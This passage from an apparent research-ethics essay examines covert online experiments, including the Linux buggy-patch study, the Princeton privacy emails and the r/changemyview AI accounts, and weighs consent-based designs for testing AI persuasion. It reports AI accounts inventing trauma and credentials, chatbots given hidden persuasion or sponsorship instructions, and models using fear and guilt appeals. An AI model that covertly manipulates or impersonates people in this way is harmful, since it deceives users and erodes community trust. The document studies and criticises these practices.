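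The main backlash came five months later, in April 2021, when the same research group submitted some other fixes of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, concluded that the experiment was still going on and told the group that his community "does not appreciate being experimented on". Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to reverse 190 earlier changes from the university and told maintainers to reject new ones by default.

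The university says that the April patches were sent in good faith, and Machek asked whether the Linux developers owed the researchers an apology as well. By then the university had suspended the research and the researchers had withdrawn their paper. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the board found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel. A reader of the board's report counted 85 developers who helped re-examine the university's past work. Reviewing three tiny patches took the maintainers little time. Most of the burden came afterwards, because they no longer knew which of the university's other contributions to trust.

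### Invented customers with questions about privacy law

Researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites respond to people who ask for their personal data under European and Californian privacy law. Their software looked for a suitable contact address on each site. If it rated an address as fairly likely to be suitable, it sent an email describing the study. If it rated the address as even more likely to be suitable, it sent one or more emails from invented customers. Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) compares this to "secret shopper" studies but does not give the total number of sites contacted.

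Princeton's IRB decided that this was not human subjects research either. The researchers explained that they were studying the practices of websites and not asking for personal information. But people still had to answer the emails, which asked for a reply within 45 days and were worded in a way that made some recipients fear a lawsuit or a regulator's attention. Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, pointed out that many businesses would pay outside lawyers to draft a response, in criticism quoted in MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, noted that many recipients seemed to be small organisations with little or no funding.

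Outsiders took months to work out who had sent the emails. A blog post from April 2021, *“Questions About GDPR Data Access Process” Spam from Virginia*, treated them as spam, and its author added the connection to Princeton only on 15 December. The researchers stopped sending emails that day. Three days later the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised but still planned to publish the results. By 21 December he had agreed to delete every response, and the team began to notify recipients. Princeton Privacy Study's *Please disregard recent email about GDPR or CCPA processes* (2021) is one of these notices.

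Critics had asked for the data to be deleted, but deleting it also meant that the recipients' time led to no published findings. Even the full data would have been a poor test of whether the deception was necessary. The software chose between the open and deceptive emails based on its confidence in the address, not at random, so different kinds of sites may have received each version.

### Two papers from 2026

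*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run from April 2025 to January 2026, that tested whether giving Reddit users awards changed how they behaved. An award is a badge on a post or comment, and each cost the researchers a dollar. Some awards came from an account that called itself a bot and others from one that claimed to be a "longtime fan and lurker", but the same software ran both. A message with each award praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the recipient had won a lottery. The software picked the message at random, so the praise was unrelated to the post.

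The study had 2,442 observations, about 270 of them in a control group that got no award. The awards did not make people post more. People who received lottery awards from the bot posted less than the control group over the next 12 hours, although the researchers did not correct this result for the many comparisons they made.

The London School of Economics approved the design. The researchers avoided forums on politics, mental health and self-help, and had GPT-4 screen individual posts for sensitive subjects. They said a realistic test required going without consent, and acknowledged "a mild form of deception". They decided against a larger sample because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone.

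Their debriefing plan is weaker. When the study is published, they intend to post once on r/all, a Reddit-wide page, describing the experiment and listing the accounts. They rejected private messages because users probably wouldn't remember the award. But the accounts had already sent each recipient a message, and many recipients had replied with thanks. A public post will presumably reach few of these people.

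Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether faking the popularity of packages, which are pieces of reusable software, makes developers download them. Criminals use this trick to spread malicious code. In May 2023, Shen and Sood had acquaintances "star", or publicly endorse, 100 new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and bought 50 more stars from a vendor for each of 25 of them. In June they downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate its public count. Neither method had a detectable effect on later downloads.

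Colorado State University's IRB reviewed the study, but Shen and Sood do not treat that as sufficient justification. They argue that attacks using fake popularity are a growing threat and that only a test on a live platform can show whether the trick works. They also say they kept the harm small and temporary by using modest doses and collecting no personal data. They acknowledge that the projects' maintainers never consented and that finding no effect does not remove this objection. Neither the main text nor the declarations include a plan to tell anyone.

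The risk to the maintainers may be larger than this account suggests. Shen and Sood recommend that GitHub flag or freeze projects that take part in coordinated manipulation. Under such a policy, the owners of the 25 projects could have come under suspicion for stars that strangers bought. The researchers also paid a business that sells fake endorsements, the trade they were warning about.

### Which features separate the cases

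| Study | Invented identity | Sensitive topic | Burden on the target | Community rule broken | Notice given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | No | Yes, emotions | Altered feed for a week | None cited | Journal article only | Note of concern; paper stands |
| Indiana, 2005 | Yes, real friends' names | Yes, passwords | Alarm, anger, password changes | Possibly the social networks' terms | Email to everyone involved | 30 complaints; paper published |
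| Minnesota, 2020 | Yes | No | Review time, then a large re-review | Real-name rule for contributors | Flaw revealed at once, study only later | University banned; paper withdrawn |
| Princeton–Radboud, 2021 | Yes | Yes, legal compliance | Staff time, legal fees, worry | None cited | Follow-up email after the outcry | Study stopped; data deleted |
| Reddit awards, 2025–26 | Yes, for the "human" accounts | Screened out | Very small | Convention that bots identify themselves | One public post planned | Two accounts restricted; paper released |
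| Stars and downloads, 2023 | Yes, the vendor's accounts | No | Small, with some risk to reputation | Probably, since GitHub removes fake stars | None described | Paper released |

Invented identities do not explain the difference in reception, and subject matter is not a reliable guide to it either. The Indiana researchers impersonated students' actual friends, which is more intimate than anything the Minnesota or Princeton teams did, yet their study had the easiest reception of the four older ones. The Facebook study used no invented identities and still drew a formal note of concern. The false claims of trauma on r/changemyview suggest that a sensitive topic can make the reaction worse, but the Linux study led to the harshest penalty, and few people would call a three-line code fix sensitive.

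Wasted work seems to matter more to how these experiments were received. The Minnesota and Princeton researchers both took time from people trying to do a job properly, some of them volunteers. Neither IRB counted this as a burden on human subjects. But the Indiana study also imposed a burden, so wasted work cannot be the whole explanation.

The most plausible difference is that the university in the Indiana study, which had some responsibility for the targeted students, knew about the test in advance, and the researchers told everyone promptly afterwards. The arrangement was imperfect because the university also employed the researchers, but when worried students called the support centre, other parts of the university already knew about the test.

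Wu and Lu later took a similar view. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they and a colleague explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the bad patches. Two days later, in their letter withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they should first have had community leaders approve the goals and methods. Like the moderators of r/changemyview, those leaders could have kept the experiment secret, but Linux leaders also review patches, so they would have had to stay out of the test.

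A less flattering explanation for the pattern is that the severity of the reaction may depend on how well the targets can organise, or on whether they notice at all. Kernel maintainers can ban a university from contributing, and website operators can hire lawyers, while a first-year student can do little more than complain. Most people who saw an inflated download count will never know about it, so we can't infer from their silence whether they would have minded.

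Six cases can't settle which explanation is right. The reception of the two recent papers is still unclear, which leaves four. If we count each of those four as either tolerated or condemned, and a coin toss decides whether it has a given feature, that feature would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The table compares five features, so the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 49%. The sample is also skewed, because it omits covert tests that nobody discovered or published. Even a feature that perfectly predicted public anger would not establish which studies were wrong to run.

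### The argument from routine company experiments

Companies run experiments on people every day without asking an ethics committee. Kramer and colleagues presented their study as one of the tests that Facebook continually runs to improve the News Feed. Readers made the argument more broadly in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One pointed out that shops vary their prices to see how sales respond and that employers send staff fake phishing emails. He thought it was absurd to treat a few bad patches as a serious breach of research ethics if nobody reviews those experiments.

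René Mayrhofer, one of the four specialists who had complained about the Linux study, replied in the same discussion. He would not call the pricing experiments ethical just because they are common, and he distinguished between changing something neutral to observe the effect and deliberately deceiving someone. His main point was that publicly funded research has to meet a higher standard than private business, so researchers cannot judge for themselves whether their experiment is acceptable. Another reader added that a workplace phishing test has a manager's approval and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as part of the job, which the Linux maintainers had not done.

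The comparison with companies works best for Facebook, which was adjusting its own product for people who had chosen to use it. Facebook had to rank posts somehow, and users already knew that they did not see everything. The comparison is much weaker for researchers who enter someone else's community under a false name. Even in Facebook's case, it shows that the rules treat companies and universities differently, which is as good a reason to review company experiments as to exempt university experiments from review.

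The defenders have a point about incentives. People could object to the Facebook experiment because its authors published it. If only published experiments draw criticism, companies will learn to publish less. The same applies to an AI developer that varies its chatbot's arguments to see which ones change users' minds. Independent review before the test would reduce this problem if it also covered experiments the company didn't plan to publish.

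## Choosing a design and deciding whether consent can be kept

Several designs stop short of a covert test, and most of them keep informed consent in some form. The table lists five of them, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated targets | How often a model uses manipulative tactics, and a guess at their effect | Whether a person changes their mind | Nobody during the test |
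| Paid participants who expect persuasion | Changes in belief or behaviour after a conversation | Whether the conversation would ever have happened | Participants |
| Participants who consent without knowing when persuasion will come | Effects in something close to ordinary use | People who would refuse to join | Participants, for longer and with less warning |
| A site interface that never posts to the live site | Reactions to content in a familiar setting | Real replies and a real audience | Participants, and the community if something leaks |
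| Covert test | Effects on people who never signed up | Private attitudes before and after, since nobody has agreed to answer questions | Targets, bystanders and the community |

The order is rough, because ten minutes with an altered web page may burden someone less than eight weeks with a chatbot that has a hidden aim. Everyone consents in the three middle designs, and the tester mainly decides how much to tell them beforehand.

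### Simulated targets

A tester can replace the human target with a second language model that plays a person of a given age, background and opinion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues attempts to check such simulations. In one, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the real average effects at about 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

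Predicting averages is easier than predicting how one person will respond to one argument. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain read comments from r/changemyview and stated their position before and after. Six models then simulated each participant from that person's demographic details, personality traits and starting position. Five of the six showed no overall lean, but their predictions of people's final positions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. All six simulated more frequent but smaller changes of position than people reported. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, which is what someone testing persuasion most wants to know. The simulations failed altogether without the real starting positions, so a tester would still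 have to survey people first.

Simulations are more useful for studying the persuader than the target, but they can be misleading about the persuader too. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with synthetic participants than with real ones, probably because the two converse differently.

Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski rehearsed a field experiment by replaying real users' opening messages to a chatbot. They wanted to see how often it would bring up universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. With the final instructions, it did so in 30% of test conversations when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against it, compared with about 3.4% in live use. The comparison is not exact, because the replayed messages came from a period when participants were doing set tasks such as researching economic data. Still, a tester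 relying on the rehearsal alone would have badly overestimated how often the persuasion reached users.

### Paid participants who expect persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding study of paid participants, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

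The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, the AI increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

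Volume seems to explain most of the lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, even over debaters who had trained against it. The result therefore depends on people being willing to read a long series of claims, and these participants were paid about £12 an hour to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

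Google DeepMind had a second language model check every Gemini 3 Pro reply in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal. On policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

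A tester who wants to know how much a model can influence people may be able to limit the risk by leaving out the nastiest tactics. That will not always work, because the manipulative version did better on some measures in the finance and health studies.

The DeepMind participants had consented without knowing everything about the studies. Those in the finance and health studies believed they were trying out a new product, and those in the policy studies could give part of their bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had made up. The researchers barred them from leaving the browser window, so they could not look it up. Some of these fictions protected participants, since someone who came to prefer a fictitious supplement could not buy it. Akbulut and colleagues accept that keeping real harm out of the experiment also makes it less realistic.

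Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when participants know exactly what a chatbot is for. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued in its favour. They chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the notice on the screen varied:

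| What participants saw | Average shift, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and banner identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same card, plus the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no notice, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The fullest card, which began with the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", roughly halved the effect. People who read it also argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

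Being completely open with people while trying to persuade them therefore changes what is being tested, but getting their consent does not necessarily change it. Everyone in this experiment had given informed consent, including the people who moved by 12.6 points, and the researchers debriefed them all at the end.

### Consent without knowing when persuasion will come

In the summer of 2026 Kalla and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered to pay them for using a new chatbot. They report that the consent process disclosed the study's length, the payments, the instructions for getting started and "the possibility of exposure to persuasive information". That list does not include the topic or the timing. The review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. During the experiment, software alerted the researchers immediately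 to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond, and a dashboard showed them the transcripts.

Participants spent about a month getting used to the chatbot, which could search the web, handle files and hold spoken conversations. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. It was to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, briefly, and at most once per conversation.
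- A control group of 1,106 used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy in the final survey.

Eight weeks of concealed persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, those effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

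One reason for the gap is that participants seldom encountered the hidden arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted group had seen one. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to everyone's version of the chatbot, and the share rose to 60%. The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, a chatbot that has to hide its persuasion loses most of its advantage.

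The comparison is somewhat biased against the hidden arguments, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the effect of some of the hidden arguments weeks later. Persuasion fades, and in the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Among Kalla's participants who had a natural opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden arguments' effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's.

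Consent did not remove the risk. In an earlier pilot, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of the chatbot. Whenever social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health and did not bring up any harms unless the user showed signs of distress. The other gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and eight weeks after the pilot ended, its users were still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They had agreed to possible persuasion, but I doubt many expected slanted health information from an assistant the researchers encouraged them to use every week. The study's ethics statement does not mention a debriefing.

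Concealed persuasion can be effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 e-book readers who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. Each chose a book from an online catalogue where the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide the promotion, 40.7% picked a sponsored book, and participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books averaged under 10%.

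The most likely reason for the difference is that these shoppers had come to the chatbot for help with the decision it was meant to influence, so it could try to influence them from the start. Salvi and colleagues also built a correction into the design. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then learned which books the chatbot had been promoting and chose again, so everyone could reverse their first choice. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, but most people who had first kept their book did so again.

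### An interface that never posts to the live site

A chatbot study cannot show how people respond to a post in a forum. Researchers have built imitation social networks for this purpose, but the participants know that nobody they care about is watching. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the real Reddit site inside a consenting participant's browser.

Their tool is a browser extension. When the participant opens a chosen Reddit page, the extension replaces the post, comments, usernames and vote counts with material the researchers wrote. The rest of the page still loads from Reddit. If the participant votes, the extension intercepts the click before Reddit's code acts on it, changes the score on the participant's screen and sends a record to the researchers. It stores comments in the same way. Nothing reaches the forum, so its members never see the invented content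 or lose time answering it.

To check that the altered pages were convincing, Mao and colleagues showed real or altered posts to 219 people and warned some of them that the content might be altered. Neither the alterations nor the warning significantly changed how unusual the pages seemed. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The test used only two posts, both from a humour forum, and the owner of one of the real posts had already deleted its text, so it was a poor standard of normality. The researchers also chose their threshold for calling the pages equivalent after collecting the data, and pages that differed moderately could still meet it. The tool works only on the older desktop version of Reddit.

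The participants are still partly deceived, because they believe their votes and comments are public. Mao and colleagues treat this as a reason for ethics review and a full debriefing. The larger scientific limit is that nobody replies to the participants, so they can react to a planted argument but cannot have a real dispute with other members or build a reputation among them.

### Does knowing about the research change the result?

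The main argument for covert tests is that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. This claim could mean several things, and the evidence is different for each.

Participants might report a change of mind to please the researchers, but this probably wasn't the main cause of the laboratory results. If it were, the people who read the chatbot's full instructions should have moved the most, since they knew exactly which answer it was pushing for. They moved half as much as the others. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. That is a fair point about the part that lasted, but it has little bearing on the much larger part that faded.

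Participants might also be on their guard, and how much this matters seems to depend on what they know. An AI label made no difference. A general warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and a "Sponsored" label on each, lowered the share choosing those books from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Only showing participants the chatbot's actual instructions just before the conversation had a large effect. Kalla's consent process was closer to the general warning, and participants went through it weeks before the hidden persuasion began.

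Even if consent had halved the effect, eight weeks of concealed persuasion without it would have moved attitudes by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of what one open conversation achieved. Nobody can measure how much consent reduces the effect without a comparison group that did not give it, but here the reduction would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

The worry that people read the messages only because they are paid has much better support. Kalla's experiment found that a conventional laboratory conversation had ten times the effect of something nearer to ordinary use. Awareness of being in a study cannot explain that gap, because both groups had consented in the same way. The laboratory figure was high mainly because the researchers had arranged for the conversation to happen. This supports critics of laboratory studies, but it also weakens the case for covert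 studies, since a field test with consent was enough to reveal the problem. Even that test may have overstated the effect of ordinary use, because participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The clearest drawback of asking for consent is its effect on who takes part. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters Kalla and colleagues invited by email enrolled. Of those who entered the main experiment, 52% were registered Democrats and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 39% and 72% of all registered voters in the three states. A covert test can reach people who would never answer such an email, but its sample isn't necessarily representative either. Posters on r/changemyview, for example, are self-selected.

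Consent also makes better measurement possible. Kalla and colleagues knew what each person thought beforehand, could choose which side to argue, and surveyed participants every week. A covert tester who could see only public behaviour would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations. A field test like this one is also harder for developers to dismiss as artificial than a laboratory result, and everyone tested had agreed to take part.

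### What only a covert test can measure

People who use a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, so Kalla's experiment cannot show what happens when an AI poses as a rape survivor or a doctor in a public forum. Readers there assume a person is describing their own life. The finding that an AI label changes nothing does not carry over to a forum either, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit it to direct conversations with a chatbot. They leave open whether labels matter in a feed, where readers may not otherwise know who wrote a post.

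Testers could still answer part of the question with consenting participants. They could use an interface like Outer Limits to show participants the same argument with and without an invented life story, compare the effects, and debrief everyone the same day. This would measure how much the invented story adds to the argument's persuasiveness, which the r/changemyview experiment could not do.

It would not show whether members come to trust a false account over several weeks, whether they or the moderators notice it, or how a discussion changes when some participants are not real people. These are effects on a community, and a public forum has no fixed list of members who could all sign a consent form. The closest equivalent to Kalla's consent process would be a notice from the moderators that some accounts may be part of an experiment over the coming months. Newcomers and passing readers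 would miss it, and regular members might start to suspect each other. It is unknown how much that suspicion would distort the results.

Some questions require a covert test, but "realism" is too vague a name for them. A tester who wants to test without consent should be able to say which effect they need to measure, why the closest design with consent would measure it inaccurately, and what a developer or platform would do differently with an accurate result.

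## Estimating the harm and the number of people exposed

Testers who can show that only a covert test would answer their question still have to estimate how it will affect people and how many it will reach. Ethics committees have mostly relied on intuition for this, and their intuitions differ. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, cite a survey in which 23% of American committee chairs rated the risk of allergy skin tests as minimal, 43% as slightly above minimal and 27% as higher still.

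Rid and colleagues propose four steps. The reviewer lists the possible harms, grades the severity of each on a seven-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, and estimates how likely each one is. The reviewer then compares that likelihood with the chance of an equally severe harm in an activity people already accept, such as driving or sport. The legal standard of minimal risk rests on a similar comparison with daily life. On the scale, a headache is a small harm and a simple fracture is a moderate one. Rid and colleagues give no examples of social or economic harm because those depend heavily on context, so anyone testing AI persuasion has to grade such harms themselves.

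### Who bears the harm

| Who bears it | Harm | Can the tester measure it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | False belief | Yes, if the target answers questions before and after | Often, if a correction reaches them |
| Target | Distress | Partly, since many people never complain | No, though support may shorten it |
| Target | Lost time | Roughly, from the length of the exchange | No, though payment can compensate |
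| Target | Profiling | Yes, from the tester's own records | Partly, by deleting the data |
| Bystanders | False belief or distress from reading the exchange | Barely | Rarely, because nobody knows who they are |
| Groups the accounts impersonate | False testimony in their name, and doubt about real members | Barely | No reliable way |
| Community | Loss of trust among members | Partly, through surveys | Slowly, if at all |

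Even mild exposure can leave people with false beliefs. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories and followed them for several weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3%. Changing the question format so that people had to choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation removed most of the increase.

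Bystanders are harder to count. On r/changemyview, the AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", a score based on readers' votes. One person can vote many times, but most readers presumably don't vote at all, so the audience was probably much larger than the group the accounts argued with. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, complain that nobody knows how many people the accounts interacted with or manipulated. Reddit might have been able to supply viewing figures, but researchers cannot ask a platform for data on a project they are hiding from it.

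The harm to impersonated groups is easy to overlook because their members may not be on the forum. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the moderators' announcement, lists one account that posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and another that posed as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Readers who believe such an account mistake AI-generated stories for real testimony. Debriefing corrects that mistake, but it may also make readers doubt the next real patient or survivor who speaks up.

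Surveys can detect some loss of trust. Kalla and colleagues found that after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, participants trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did but were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Researchers who asked only about trust would have missed the damage. These participants had agreed to possible persuasion, so their responses are a poor guide to how people react when they discover a covert test. A tester cannot observe that reaction until the test is over.

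A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report argued that the r/changemyview experiment had only broken trust that was already misplaced. This is partly right, since members of a forum full of undisclosed bots are better off knowing about them. But their new suspicion also falls on human members who are telling the truth, and the researchers had added to the number of fake accounts.

### How many people the test needs

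Researchers had a practical reason to keep experiments small when every participant required money and laboratory time. Online, adding another thousand people may cost almost nothing. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* therefore recommends calculating the necessary sample size to avoid both exposing too many people and studying too few.

For two equal groups and an outcome such as a rating, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives this approximation:

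n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

- n is the number of people in each group.
- d is the effect: the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.
- z₁ sets the rate of false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a tester comparing two groups that do not really differ will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and z₁ is 1.96.
- z₂ sets the power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

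With these values, n is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

When the outcome is a success or a failure, such as whether a comment earns a delta, the tester can use a similar formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the square brackets contain the variation in the outcomes. The table applies the formulas to results from Kalla's experiment and r/changemyview.

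| Comparison | Difference | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation against none | 0.36 standard deviations | About 121 people |
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments against none | 0.034 standard deviations | About 13,600 people |
| Personalised AI comments against the human baseline | 0.18 against 0.03 | About 62 posts |
| Personalised against generic AI comments | 0.18 against 0.168 | About 15,660 posts |

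*Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula for success rates, which gives 65 and about 15,670 for the last two rows.

In four months, the r/changemyview researchers collected 478 usable posts, or about 159 per condition if the groups were equal. That was more than twice as many as they needed to show that personalised comments beat the human baseline, but only about 1% of what they needed to tell whether personalising helped. At that pace, a test of personalisation large enough to detect the difference they observed would have taken almost 22 years.

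The researchers could not have known in advance that the difference would be so small, but they could have calculated how small a difference their study could detect. With 159 posts in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from profiling only if it raised the success rate from about 17% to about 30%. Detecting an increase from 17% to 22%, which would matter to anyone running a propaganda campaign, would have taken about 980 posts per group.

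The personalised condition had a harm of its own, because it involved profiling people. If the groups were equal in size, the researchers profiled the writers of about 350 posts. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes a rule from medical ethics under which a committee judges each procedure separately, so that the benefits of one cannot justify the risks of another. By this rule, the comparison with human members cannot justify the profiling. The profiling could be justified only by showing whether personalisation works, and the study was too small to show that unless the researchers had good reason to expect a very large effect. Without such a reason, the profiling had no research benefit to weigh against its harm.

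A better analysis can also reduce the number of people exposed. *Bit by Bit* notes that the Facebook researchers could have compared how much each user's language changed, not just what the groups wrote during the experiment. In similar online experiments, this cut the statistical variance by about half, which suggests that Facebook might have spared about 350,000 people. Kalla and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measurements of each participant's views, which gave them about half the margin of error of a simple comparison of the same people. That is equivalent to roughly quadrupling the sample size. A covert tester without such measurements may have to expose several times as many people to answer the same question.

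### Limits to set before the test

The tester can turn these estimates into limits and write them down before posting anything. The limit on the number of people exposed should include people whose data the tester later discards. The r/changemyview researchers discarded 55% of their posts, which added nothing to their main results. At that rate, a tester who needs 62 usable posts should expect to comment on about 138.

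A cap also needs to limit harm beyond the targets, and research on elections offers a way to do this without knowing how large the harm will be. In *Making a Difference*, Slough (2024) assumes the worst case, that the experimental message changes the vote of everyone who receives it. If researchers send it to 1% of registered voters, at most 1% can switch. Each switch from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes, so the margin moves by at most two percentage points. Slough would allow the experiment only if the predicted margin is larger than that, after allowing for forecast error.

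*Ethics in the Era of Big Experiments* (Harvey, 2016) describes an experiment in Montana whose sample made up 30% of registered voters. Researchers sent mailers to about 100,000 people in that sample, or about 15% of the electorate, so under Slough's rule they would have needed a race with a predicted margin of more than 30 points. Few researchers seem to make this calculation. Slough examined 129 registered plans for electoral experiments and found only two that discussed whether the experiment could change the result.

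The method fails if the effect can spread to everyone. Slough concludes that, in that case, no experiment in a contested election can pass. A public forum has the same problem, because anyone can read a comment and repeat it elsewhere. A tester can reduce the spread by posting less often and in fewer threads, but cannot set a firm upper limit on it as they could with private messages. Even private messages can spread by word of mouth.

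Some topics and people should be off limits from the start. A persuasion test has even more reason than the Reddit awards study to avoid forums on politics, mental health and self-help. Excluding vulnerable people is harder. Sen and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances, not on belonging to a fixed group, but a covert tester can learn a stranger's circumstances only by investigating them. Screening out teenagers or people in crisis could therefore require profiling, which the tester should avoid. The tester can reduce this problem by judging only the post itself and skipping it if it shows any sign that the writer is distressed or young, though some vulnerable people will give no sign.

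The tester should also never let the AI invent trauma or credentials when it talks to people who haven't consented, because a test with consenting participants can show how much a false life story adds to an argument.

Someone should review every message against written criteria before it goes out. The *Can AI Change Your View?* researchers did not define the "harmful or unethical" content they were checking for, and their review let through a comment accusing members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. More useful criteria would exclude any first-person claim about the writer's life or work, any accusation against a group, and any factual claim without a source. The first criterion alone would have stopped about 43% of the comments in the archive, going by Jaidka and Ahmed's count of adopted identities. The reviewer should not need the posts for their own paper.

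Finally, the tester needs a stopping rule that specifies which events end the test early and who decides. A target in distress, an objection from the moderators, or an answer to the research question should each be enough. If usable posts arrived at a steady rate, each condition on r/changemyview would have reached 62 usable posts after about seven weeks, yet the experiment ran for about four months. A tester who keeps checking the data and stops at the first significant result will get false positives more than 5% of the time, so the plan has to fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. Stopping early does not help people who have already read the comments.

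### The harm that nobody can calculate

The moderators of r/changemyview objected that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." A forum's loss of trust is hard to estimate because there is no unit for it, a single forum has no control group, and much of the loss may depend on how news of the experiment comes out. A formal estimate could therefore make matters worse if reviewers add up the harms they can measure and treat the rest as zero. Something like this may have happened in Zurich, where the university called the experiment's risks "minimal" and gave trauma, a harm to individuals, as its only example.

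Sen and colleagues accept that a precise calculation is impossible, and instead ask researchers for a structured justification that explains why the test is warranted, how they have limited exposure, what remains uncertain, and how they will watch for harm that emerges later. Bernabe and colleagues defend rough scores because two reviewers who score each harm separately can see exactly where they disagree. The university and the moderators might have scored lost time similarly and trust very differently, and could then have argued about trust directly.

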